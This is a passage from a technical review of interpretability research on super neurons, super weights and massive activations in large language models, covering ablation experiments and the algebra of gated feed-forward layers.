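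Still, the agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations. Yu and colleagues, Yona and colleagues and Oh and colleagues all use the hidden activations, and if one neuron fires far more strongly than the rest, almost any rule based on activations will find it. Their agreement mostly means that the choice of rule makes little difference for the top neuron or two. The result from Li and colleagues is more informative because they use vector lengths, which don't involve activations, and still single out 7890. The scores from Mao and colleagues fall in between, since they come from the weights but depend on a channel found by running the model.

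### Why the indices survive fine-tuning

Oh and colleagues list neurons for the base and instruction-tuned versions of ten models. The top neuron is the same in all ten pairs, and the second is the same in every pair except Mixtral's. Most changes are further down the list. In Llama-3.1-405B, for example, the third and fourth neurons swap places and a new one comes fifth. Yu and colleagues likewise found that the super weights of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B keep their coordinates after instruction tuning.

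The pair 2427 and 198 also appears in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on text from its reasoning model, R1. Llama-3.1-8B is Meta's update of Llama-3-8B, so the indices match across Meta's two releases as well.

It makes sense that super neurons keep their indices through ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts weights gradually and is unlikely to move a neuron's function to another index. But the numbering of hidden neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights gives exactly the same model, so a separate training run would reuse an index only by chance. Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B have the same dimensions, but their super neurons are 7003 and 7890. In contrast, neuron 7310 ranks first in both Mistral-7B and Mixtral. Mixtral has eight parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer, and the shared index suggests that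 Mistral built at least one of them from Mistral-7B's weights.

The base model's index is therefore a sensible first guess for a fine-tuned model. It may be wrong if someone has removed neurons, since the remaining ones get new numbers.

Renumbering might also explain why the two neurons in Ministral-3-3B are 0 and 2. With thousands of neurons in arbitrary order, the chance that both would be among the first three is below one in a million. A programming error seems less likely because Mao and colleagues noticed that column 0 was one of the concentrated ones in this model, and used column 1 as the ordinary column for comparison instead of their usual column 0. Mistral made the Ministral 3 models by pruning a larger model, and a pruning program that sorts neurons by importance would put the super neurons at the front. This is only a guess, since Mao and colleagues offer no explanation, but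 it would be easy to test by checking whether neurons 0 and 2 fire strongly at the first token.

### Why large weights are not enough

How strongly a neuron fires depends on both the length of its vectors and how well they align with the input. Suppose neuron A has a gate vector of length 3 and neuron B has one of length 1, in a model with 4,096 channels where the normalised input has length 64. If A's vector is unrelated to the input, a typical cosine similarity is about 1/64, so its gate receives an input of about 3. If B's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5, its gate receives 32. Ranking by length would pick A, even though B responds about ten times as strongly.

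Size is also an unreliable guide to which single weights matter. Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 other large weights from Llama-7B, some of them larger than the super weight, with little damage to the model.

Subramanian and colleagues provide the most direct test. They ranked individual weights by size across all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Eight of the ten largest and 52 of the 100 largest were in down-projections, which seemed promising. Yet in five models, removing the weights they picked this way had no measurable effect. In five others, removing the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had found from activations made the models' predictions collapse. (For two of those, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, the methods section says that the coordinates came from the ranking by size.)

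Five models were unaffected in the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, who conclude that not every language model depends on super weights. A search that picked the wrong weights would give the same result, so the experiment doesn't establish this. Mao and colleagues found concentrated columns in one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose instruction-tuned version was another of the five. The experiment also doesn't rule out the method of Li and colleagues, which measures whole gate and up vectors instead of single weights.

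### How many neurons count

The groups mostly agree on which neuron ranks first, but not on how many neurons to include. For Llama-2-7B, Yu and colleagues find one neuron, Yona and colleagues find two, as do Mao and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues list five, though all their lists have five. Li and colleagues set no cut-off.

Mao and colleagues do give numbers, but their rule returns at most three neurons. It returns three for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so that model may have more. Their cosine filter can also reject neurons that matter. Suppose two neurons produce the whole spike in equal parts, one writing only to channel A and the other only to channel B. Each down vector then has a cosine of about 0.71 with the combined output, so the filter rejects both.

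Models commonly seem to have two or three super neurons rather than one. Mao and colleagues found a single dominant column only in Llama-3.2-1B, while the other five models each had two or three that wrote to the same few channels. The filter explains part of the similarity between these columns, because two vectors that both closely match the output must also resemble each other.

The count also depends on whether one counts super weights or the neurons they belong to. Phi-3-mini's six super weights belong to two neurons. OLMo-7B has four super weights, each in a different neuron and layer, and all of them write to channel 269. One of the four is in layer 24 of 32, although Yu and colleagues state that super weights are always in an early layer. A definition of super neurons restricted to early layers would exclude that weight's neuron.

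Searching only one layer can also miss neurons. Oh and colleagues list five for Phi-3-mini, all from layer 2, and omit neuron 2723 in layer 4. Their plots show that the Phi-3 models amplify the spike a few more times after it first appears, so the later layers are worth searching too.

A single cut-off might not suit every model. Oh and colleagues kept only the top neurons' gate and up weights in the spike FFN and set the rest of those two matrices to zero. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, one neuron was enough to keep accuracy near its original level, but models with 70 billion or more needed the top 30.

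## Testing a candidate by removing it

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a candidate neuron by removing it and measuring the damage. In Llama-7B, setting one output weight of neuron 7003 to zero wrecks the model, yet overwriting the same neuron at every token except the first changes almost nothing. These published results seem contradictory, but both are probably right because zeroing the weight also removes its effect at the first token, which the overwriting leaves intact.

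### Choosing what to remove

At token $t$, the spike FFN turns the stream $h_t$ into

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_j a_{t,j}\,d_j$$

An experimenter can set different parts of this sum to zero. Setting $a_{t,j}$ to zero removes everything neuron $j$ writes at token $t$. Zeroing the neuron's gate, up or output vector does the same at every token, since any of these makes $a_{t,j}d_j$ zero. Setting a single entry of $d_j$ to zero removes only what the neuron writes to that channel. Setting one channel of $h'_t$ to zero removes the channel's whole value, including what other neurons and earlier layers wrote to it.

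Removing $a_{t,j}$ is the only way to test the neuron as a whole. If a model collapses after losing a channel's value, it depends on the massive activation, but this doesn't show which neuron produced it. A model that keeps working without one of the neuron's output weights may still depend on the neuron, because the neuron also writes to other channels.

The choice of tokens also matters. Changing a weight affects every token in the text, but an activation can be changed for the first token only, or for all the others.

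Researchers usually remove a candidate by setting it to zero, but zero may be far from anything the later layers normally receive, so some use a typical value instead. For most parts of a model, the choice makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaced the activations of the 1 percent of units most involved in various grammatical tasks, once with zero and once with an average activation. In five model families whose average activations were close to zero, the two methods caused nearly the same pattern of damage, with correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing ordinary weights with zero or with the overall mean had almost identical effects.

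A super neuron is an extreme exception because its typical value at the first token is enormous. The replacement average must also be taken over the right tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 500 at the first token and 0.05 at each of the other 999. Its average over all tokens is about 0.55, so writing that average into the first token removes 99.9 percent of the spike, which is nearly the same as zeroing it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies the parts of a model that perform particular tasks, avoids this by computing a separate mean for each position. That works for the first token but not for a spike at the first full stop, because the position of the first full stop varies between texts.

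### One weight in Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues zeroed a single weight in Llama-7B, the super weight that links neuron 7003 to channel 3968, and ran seven benchmarks without giving the model worked examples. Six are multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and SciQ (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to). In the seventh, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

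| Llama-7B, accuracy in percent | Intact | Super weight zeroed | 7,000 other large weights zeroed | Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 | 26.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 | 54.63 |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 | 56.93 |
| LAMBADA | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 | 12.79 |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 | 67.95 |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 | 61.70 |
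| WinoGrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 | 70.01 |
| Mean | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 | 50.09 |

Guessing would give a mean of about 29, so the damaged model is only slightly better than chance. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Removing the 7,000 other weights is a good control because it rules out the possibility that Llama-7B collapses whenever it loses a large weight.

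Yu and colleagues also tested whether the weight matters only because it helps produce the massive activation. They kept the weight at zero and restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. The mean rose to 50.09 (49.94 in their text), which they describe as recovering about 42 percent of the drop.

That figure is unreliable. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande equal the intact model's to two decimals, while on each of the other five tasks it recovers at most 43 percent of the loss. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions and WinoGrande 1,267, so the two models would have to answer exactly the same number of questions correctly on each task. The most likely explanation seems to be that the intact model's results were copied by mistake. Without those two tasks, the recovery is 31 percent. If the restored model recovered nothing on them, the figure for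 all seven would be 26 percent.

Perplexity recovered even less, falling only to 721 on WikiText-2. Training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale the model regained about a tenth of what it had lost.

Removing the super weight from Llama-7B also makes the model favor stopwords, the very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. Over 500 prompts from LAMBADA, the probability of "the" rose to about twice its usual level, that of the full stop to five times and that of the comma to ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords.

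The shift toward stopwords could also happen simply because the model can no longer use the context. It then does best by guessing the most frequent tokens, which are stopwords. The shift is easy to see on LAMBADA, where the right answer is usually a name or a noun. Damaging the model equally badly elsewhere and checking for the same shift would help separate the two explanations.

Besides removing super weights, Yu and colleagues multiplied them by factors from 0 to 3. In each model size they tested, some factor above 1 improved accuracy very slightly. Reducing a neuron's activation usually does less harm than setting it to zero. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) scaled the activations of a small set of critical neurons, chosen by its own method, in two 70-billion-parameter models. Perplexity was worst when the scaling factor was zero.

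### Five neurons in Llama 3

Oh and colleagues removed whole neurons by zeroing the gate and up vectors of the five with the largest activations in the spike FFN. They also tried the reverse, keeping those five and zeroing all the other rows of the gate and up matrices. The table gives mean accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with mean perplexity on three text collections in brackets.

| Model | Intact | Five neurons zeroed | Only those five kept |
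|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0 (8.2) | 39.4 (123) | 71.0 (21.0) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1 (5.4) | 38.9 (7,707) | 59.4 (6.9) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, in 8-bit form | 81.3 (3.6) | 38.1 (1,135) | 76.4 (5.8) |

Guessing gives 40 percent on these benchmarks, so all three models, including the largest, did no better than guessing. With its five neurons removed, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B responded to a question by just repeating the prompt.

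Zeroing all but five of the neurons in one layer of Llama-3-8B removes 14,331 neurons but lowers accuracy by just two points. This result also makes up for a control that Oh and colleagues don't report, which is zeroing five random neurons from the layer. If removing all the others lowers accuracy so little, removing five of them should barely change it.

The 70-billion-parameter model behaved differently from the others. With only five neurons left in the layer, its accuracy fell to chance level on ARC-Challenge (25.6 percent) and from 85.8 to 45.9 percent on ARC-Easy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it lost less than two points, and its perplexity rose only a little. Oh and colleagues do not explain this unevenness, but it shows that a model can be seriously damaged without a large rise in perplexity.

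Oh and colleagues infer from these results that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights. The data support only the weaker claim that the other neurons in this one layer matter little.

### Zeroing the massive activation, or fixing it at its mean

In their 2024 paper on massive activations, Sun and colleagues edited the residual stream and left the weights unchanged. At the layer where massive activations first appear, they set these activations to zero or to their average over 100 texts, then ran the rest of the model as usual.

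| | Llama-2-7B: WikiText perplexity | Llama-2-7B: mean accuracy | Llama-2-13B: WikiText perplexity | Llama-2-13B: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

In Llama-2-7B, this changes at most four numbers in the residual stream. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect on performance.

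The model collapses when its massive activations are set to zero, but it works just as well when they are set to their mean. The mean is the same for every text, so it can't carry any information about what the text says. The model therefore depends on the values being present and large, but not on their varying. This is why the 2024 paper describes them as biases, fixed numbers that a model adds regardless of its input.

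Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, both with and without a BOS token at the start. They dealt with the averaging problem by computing one mean for massive activations at the first token and another for those at later tokens. These are their perplexities on WikiText with the BOS token included:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
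|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | $2.76\times10^{24}$ | 6.40 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
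| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting the candidate neuron's activation to its mean is harmless in every model, but setting it to zero ruins some models and barely affects others. GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, which are not in the table, also hardly changed. Size and family don't predict the effect of zeroing, which badly damages Gemma-3-4B but leaves the smaller and larger Gemma-3 models nearly unharmed.

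### Models that resist

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models depend on their massive activations, only a weak pattern. Models tend to collapse when these activations are set to zero if the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat and drop at the end. Falcon-2-11B, whose values rise in several steps, was nearly unharmed. Gemma-7B is an exception, since it collapses even though its largest values come in the last layer.

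The pattern may partly reflect the method. Owen and colleagues zero the values once, where they first appear. This permanently removes a spike that forms in one layer, but if a model builds its spike over several layers, later layers may rebuild much of it, and the test then understates how much the model depends on it. The method can't fully explain the pattern, because the values keep growing through the layers in both Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B, yet only Gemma-3-4B performs much worse when they are zeroed.

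Oh and colleagues also found models that resisted removal. Llama models weakened noticeably after losing three neurons, and Mistral-7B after losing five. Phi-3-medium was much less affected than the smaller Phi-3-mini. For Mixtral, they targeted only the expert that handles the BOS token in the spike layer. Accuracy fell considerably once they had removed 50 of its neurons, but the model didn't break down completely. Gemma-2 models were almost unaffected however many neurons they removed, even when they set the layer's entire gate and up matrices to zero.

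For Phi-3-medium, Oh and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. Phi-3 uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each block's output during training, and the medium model trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the mini. Longer training with dropout might teach a model not to rely on a few neurons. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the published description of Phi-3 doesn't give the dropout settings. The removal may also have been incomplete, because Phi-3 models amplify the spike again in later layers and Oh and colleagues removed neurons from only one layer.

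Gemma-2 has an extra normalisation step after each block, so that the stream receives

$$h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)))$$

Oh and colleagues point to this extra step and to the weak attention sinks in the family. The step limits how much any one layer can add, and the large values in Gemma-2 build up gradually instead of appearing at once, so removing five neurons from one early layer should have little effect. Gemma-2-2B supports this reading. Removing the neurons barely affected it, but its perplexity rose from 8 to 102 when Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations themselves. This model therefore depends on massive activations, but not on the neurons that Oh and colleagues removed.

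A null result therefore means little unless the experimenter also checks that the spike has gone, which only requires looking at the residual stream again after removing the candidate. Yu and colleagues checked this in Llama-7B and found a quarter of the spike still there, which makes the model's collapse more striking.

### Sparing the first token

Yona and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of everyone else. They wanted to stop a failure in which a long run of one repeated word sets off the sink neuron as if each copy were the first token. Their patch for Llama-2-7B works on neuron 7890. While the model reads the prompt, the patch takes the neuron's up-projection value at the second token, where the neuron is normally quiet, and writes it over the values at all later tokens. It uses the same value for every token the model then generates. They tested patched versions of three models:

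| Benchmark | Llama-7B: before → after | Llama-2-7B: before → after | Mistral-7B-Instruct: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 29.81 → 29.93 | 41.20 → 42.17 | 53.41 → 52.58 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97 → 56.95 | 57.12 → 57.13 | 56.23 → 55.75 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 31.21 → 29.38 | 34.15 → 34.39 | 53.37 → 52.26 |
| WinoGrande | 69.93 → 69.93 | 68.98 → 69.06 | 69.30 → 68.82 |
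| ARC | 41.89 → 42.15 | 43.52 → 43.34 | 50.17 → 49.66 |

The largest change is a loss of 1.83 points, which is too small to be a collapse. Mistral gets slightly worse on all five benchmarks, by 0.7 points on average, so the patch may have a small but real effect on that model.

The results appear to conflict because the patch leaves the first token unchanged, and the model depends on the neuron's output there. Llama-7B gives the clearest comparison because both groups studied its neuron 7003. Setting the neuron's super weight to zero for every token lowers HellaSwag accuracy from 56.93 to 30.68. Holding the neuron at a quiet value everywhere except the first token barely changes accuracy, from 56.97 to 56.95.

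The 2024 results for Llama-2-13B support the same conclusion. That model has only two massive activations, both in the first token's vector, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

Mao and colleagues also intervened only at the first token, but they measured attention instead of accuracy. In Llama-3.2-1B, they overwrote the gating channel in the spike FFN's input, which is normally about 8.8 at the first token. Across ten sentences, the first token's sink score in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 once the channel's value was −7.5 or lower, and at −25 the massive activations had disappeared. The remaining 0.46 doesn't necessarily mean that half the sink survived, because in a ten-token sentence, attention spread evenly over the tokens each position can see would already give a score of 0.29.

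The result of that experiment depended on the replacement value. The sink score stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including zero, so someone who had only zeroed the channel would have concluded that it has nothing to do with the attention sink.

The partial recovery in Llama-7B is puzzling, given the importance of the first token. Zeroing one output weight changes one channel, so putting the correct value back at the first token should make that token's vector identical to the intact model's in this layer and every later one. Any remaining damage then has to come from other tokens. But the patch interferes with the same neuron at all the other tokens and does almost no harm. It leaves a quiet value there instead of zero, but that difference should matter little. An exact restoration should therefore have brought the model nearly back to normal.

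Maybe the restored value was slightly wrong, or it reached the first token in only some of the tests. In that case, the perfect recoveries on HellaSwag and WinoGrande could be genuine and the other five scores faulty. Either way, 42 percent is a poor estimate of how much of the super weight's effect depends on the massive activation.

### Dependence and purpose

Collapse after a removal shows that a trained model depends on the neuron, but not what the neuron is for or whether a model has to have one. Every later layer was trained with the spike present, so removing it gives those layers a first-token input unlike any in training. They might fail because they have lost something useful, or just because the input is so unusual. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with hardly any massive activations that predicted text about as well as the standard design.

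Fixing the values at their mean shows that they can be constant. It doesn't explain why the model uses a constant there, because it leaves the first token almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues, who named super neurons, do not remove one. Instead, they turn the token at index 10 into a new attention sink, either by stopping it from attending to earlier tokens or by exaggerating how far its attention output differs from the average. They explain this by a chain of events in which the unusual attention output activates the super neuron, but their evidence for the neuron's role is its large weights and its activity at the first token. Repeating the experiment with neuron 7890 silenced at index 10 would test this directly. If the chain is right, the new sink should weaken or fail to appear.

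## How the neuron turns a moderate input into a massive activation

RMSNorm keeps a super neuron's input moderate, but the spike FFN of Llama-2-7B adds values in the thousands to the first token. Most of the gain occurs because a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the same input. If an input makes both values ten times larger, the activation becomes a hundred times larger.

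### An example with three neurons

Suppose a feed-forward layer has only three hidden neurons. Let $s$ be a unit vector, and let $p = s\cdot x$ be the component of the input $x$ along $s$. With 4,096 channels, $x$ has length 64 after RMSNorm, so $p$ can range from −64 to 64, but its size is typically about 1 for an input unrelated to $s$.

- Neuron A has the same gate and up vector, $2s$. It writes to channel 1 with a weight of 1.5 and to channel 2 with a weight of −0.9.
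- Neuron B has the gate vector $2s$, but its up vector is $2t$, where $t$ is at right angles to $s$. It writes to other channels.
- Neuron C has the same gate and up vector, $s$. It writes to channel 1 with a weight of 0.5 and to channel 2 with a weight of 0.6.

Two tokens now enter the layer. Both have a component of 1 along $t$, but the first has $p = 20$ and the second has $p = 1$.

| | First token, $p=20$ | Ordinary token, $p=1$ |
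|---|---|---|
| Activation of A | 1,600 | 3.5 |
| Activation of B | 80 | 3.5 |
| Activation of C | 400 | 0.7 |
| Output in channel 1 | 2,600 | 5.7 |
| Output in channel 2 | −1,200 | −2.7 |

The first token's $p$ is 20 times as large, but A's activation is about 450 times as large. A neuron with the same gate vector but no multiplication, such as a ReLU neuron in an older network, would have an activation of only 40 on the first token.

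The two channels also keep nearly the same ratio, about −2.2 for the first token and −2.1 for the other. A and C write different patterns, but both activations grow with $p^2$, so the mixture stays the same. (The small difference arises because SiLU bends near zero.)

A and B have equally long vectors, so the comparison shows what alignment contributes. If $\theta$ is the angle between a neuron's gate and up vectors, and SiLU leaves the gate's reading unchanged, then the largest activation that any input of length $R$ can produce is

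$$\max_{\lVert x\rVert=R}(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)=R^2\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

Perfect alignment therefore only doubles the maximum compared with vectors at right angles. It has a bigger effect on which inputs come close to the maximum, since B fires strongly only for inputs with large components in two directions, while one direction is enough for A.

### Why the two input vectors line up

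Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) tracked this alignment during training in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*. They trained a model with the Llama-2-7B design using 8-bit numbers. Training broke down after about 200 billion tokens, which they traced to hidden neurons with extreme activations. In one such neuron, the gate and up vectors were weakly correlated early on, but their correlation rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens while both vectors grew longer.

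Fishman and colleagues also offer a proof that training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, must lead to this result. Suppose the loss has stopped changing and the gate is either wide open or firmly shut for every input. Then the two vectors satisfy

$$u = A\,g,\qquad g = A\,u$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix built from the neuron's inputs. They conclude that $u$ equals either $g$ or $-g$. With $u=-g$ the activation still grows with the square, but it is negative.

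The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The equations give $A^2g=g$, which also holds if $g$ is the sum of a part that $A$ leaves unchanged and a part whose sign $A$ flips. In that case $u$ and $g$ can point in quite different directions. A neuron that had to learn the product of two unrelated features would be an example. But the argument does work for a neuron whose gate opens for only one kind of input, because $A$ then has a single direction and both vectors have to lie along it. A super neuron is close to this case, so weight decay is a plausible reason for its alignment. Weight decay would also explain why the vectors point towards the input that fires the neuron.

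However, the neurons in that training run may not be super neurons. Their extreme activations were sporadic and appeared only after about 200 billion tokens, whereas Sun and colleagues found massive activations in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

Other work on low-precision training also attributes the large values to the multiplication. *Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback* (2025) reports that outliers stay below 127 in models built like GPT-2 but reach hundreds or thousands in models with gated feed-forward layers. *PowLU* (2026) proposes a replacement for SwiGLU because SwiGLU's output approaches the square of a large input, and tests it in models of up to 124 billion parameters. Multiplication makes a large gain easy to reach, but Sun and colleagues got spikes almost as large from an ungated design. The models in the GPT-2 comparison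 also differ in ways other than gating.

### One trigger direction for all the spike channels

Sun and colleagues extend the same reasoning from one neuron to a whole layer. They ran 1,024 sentences through Llama-2-7B and compared the gate readings before and after SiLU. For spike tokens, SiLU changed little, so they left it out. Each neuron's activation then becomes $(g_j\cdot h)(u_j\cdot h)$, where $h$ is the normalised input, and the layer's output in channel $k$ is

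$$y_k \approx \sum_j (d_j)_k\,(g_j\cdot h)(u_j\cdot h) = h^\top U_k\,h$$

with $U_k$ the matrix whose norm identifies spike channels in the weights. Swapping the rows and columns of $U_k$ doesn't change the result, so one can replace it with the average of the two versions:

$$S_k=\tfrac12\,(U_k+U_k^\top),\qquad y_k\approx h^\top S_k\,h=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(s_i\cdot h)^2$$

Because $S_k$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_i$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the gain along its eigenvector. The layer projects the input onto each eigenvector, squares the projection, multiplies it by the gain, and sums the results.

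For an ordinary channel in Llama-2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. For a spike channel, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, and the sum shrinks to a single term:

$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s_\star\cdot h)^2$$

Sun and colleagues report that all the spike channels have nearly the same leading eigenvector $s_\star$, the trigger direction, but they don't quantify the similarity. Only the gain $\lambda_k$ differs between channels. If an input has a large component along $s_\star$, all the spike channels receive large values at once. The ratio between any two of these values is the ratio of their gains, whatever the input. Their signs are fixed too, because each gain multiplies a square, which is never negative.

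In the three-neuron example, the trigger direction is $s$, and the weights determine each channel's gain. A contributes $1.5\times2\times2=6$ to channel 1 and C contributes $0.5\times1\times1=0.5$, for a total gain of 6.5. Channel 2 has a total gain of −3. Multiplying these gains by $20^2=400$ gives the 2,600 and −1,200 in the table. A single neuron with aligned vectors always gives each channel one leading eigenvector, and several neurons share that eigenvector if their vectors all lie along the same line. Sun and colleagues' account and the super-neuron description are therefore two ways of writing the same sum.

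Their derivation has a slip in its last line, which rewrites the result in terms of the angle between the input and the trigger direction. The normalised input has length $\sqrt d$, so $s_\star\cdot h=\sqrt d\cos(s_\star,h)$, and squaring gives

$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2(s_\star,h)$$

Sun and colleagues print $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos(s_\star,h)$, without the square. In the example, the cosine is $20/64$, so the printed formula would give 130 instead of 2,600. It would also reverse the sign of the spike for an input pointing the opposite way, while the squared formula gives the same sign for both directions. The line before the printed formula is correct, and their later results don't depend on the mistake.

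The corrected formula helps explain why so few tokens spike. For an input whose direction is unrelated to $s_\star$, the squared cosine averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. A perfectly aligned input gives $\lambda_k d$, which is 4,096 times as much in Llama-2-7B. Even an input with a cosine of 0.1 gives only 1 percent of the maximum.

### How far the direction is really shared

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, tested this account on a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama-style model that they had trained on 5 billion tokens. They compared ten massive channels with ten ordinary ones. The massive channel had the larger leading eigenvalue in about 99 percent of the possible pairs, which supports an unusually high gain. But the typical cosine similarity between the leading eigenvectors of the massive channels was 0.53, only slightly above the 0.46 for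 ordinary channels. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that each massive channel has its own direction.

That conclusion seems too strong. In a model with 2,048 channels, two unrelated directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.53 indicates substantial sharing, but surprisingly, ordinary channels share almost as much. A super neuron could produce both results. Its gate and up vectors are so long that they can supply the leading eigenvector even for channels where its output weight is modest. Much of the layer would then share the direction, and the output weights would determine which channels get a spike. In their introduction, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues similarly call the direction generic and say that the down-projection selects the channels.

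The figure of 0.53 may also understate the similarity in the layer that creates the spike. The results table describes it as an average over layers, while the appendix defines it as a maximum. If it is an average, it includes many layers that don't create the spike. Repeating the measurement in the spike FFN alone would show whether the similarity is higher there.

Their results suggest that one term is not always enough. The leading eigenvalue was typically 0.39 times the norm of $S_k$, far above the 0.044 expected by chance. But the squared norm is the sum of all the squared eigenvalues, and the leading eigenvalue's square is only about 15 percent of that sum. The other terms could matter for some inputs. If they do, the ratios between channels would vary more than in Llama-2-7B.

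Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that, among the massive channels, those with most of their down-projection weight on a few hidden neurons had a larger $U_k$. This fits the idea that a small group of neurons produces most of the massive activation, since spreading a channel's weights over thousands of unrelated neurons would dilute any one direction.

The trigger direction overlaps very little with the massive channels. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, only 3.1 percent of its squared length lay in the ten massive channels. A feed-forward layer can therefore write a huge value to a channel even though its gate and up weights are nearly insensitive to the value already there. During training, this low sensitivity became detectable after about 2,300 steps and the high gain after 4,500. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this order doesn't prove that one caused the other.

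### Whether SiLU can be left out

Leaving out SiLU is the weakest step in the derivation by Sun and colleagues. Mao and colleagues tested this step by comparing the gate readings of all hidden neurons at the first token before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity between the two sets of readings and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. The last two columns of the table refer to Mao and colleagues' own explanation, in which one input channel controls the spike.

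| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths | Gating channel | Value that goes with a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | large positive |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | large positive |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | large positive |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | large negative |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | large negative |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | large negative |

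Mao and colleagues accept the assumption only for Llama-2-7B, the model in which Sun and colleagues had checked it. The assumption is nearly as accurate for DeepSeek's model, but in the two Qwen models SiLU removes most of the signal.

However, this test includes thousands of neurons that contribute little to the spike. For example, if one super neuron in a layer had a gate reading of 20 and the other 8,191 neurons had readings of −3, SiLU would leave the 20 as it is and shrink each −3 to −0.14. The cosine similarity would be 0.60 and the ratio of lengths 0.09, so the layer would fail the test badly, even though leaving out SiLU would barely change the super neuron's activation. The low values in the Qwen models show that many gates are shut, but not that the super neurons' activations have stopped growing quadratically.

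Shut gates are a problem for $U_k$ and $S_k$ because both include every neuron in full. Mao and colleagues' theorem avoids this by leaving out the neurons whose gates are shut.

### The gating channel

Mao and colleagues pick one channel $i$ of the spike FFN's input, let its value $x$ grow and hold all the other channels fixed. Neuron $j$'s two readings are then

$$g_j\cdot h=(g_j)_i\,x+b_j,\qquad u_j\cdot h=(u_j)_i\,x+c_j$$

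where $b_j$ and $c_j$ come from the other channels and don't change. Once $x$ is large enough, these constants hardly matter. If $(g_j)_i$ is positive, the gate opens and SiLU passes the reading on almost unchanged. If it is negative, the gate shuts and the neuron drops out. Each remaining activation grows like $(g_j)_i(u_j)_i\,x^2$, so the layer's output is

$$y(h)=x^2\sum_j\alpha_j\,\omega_j+o(x^2)$$

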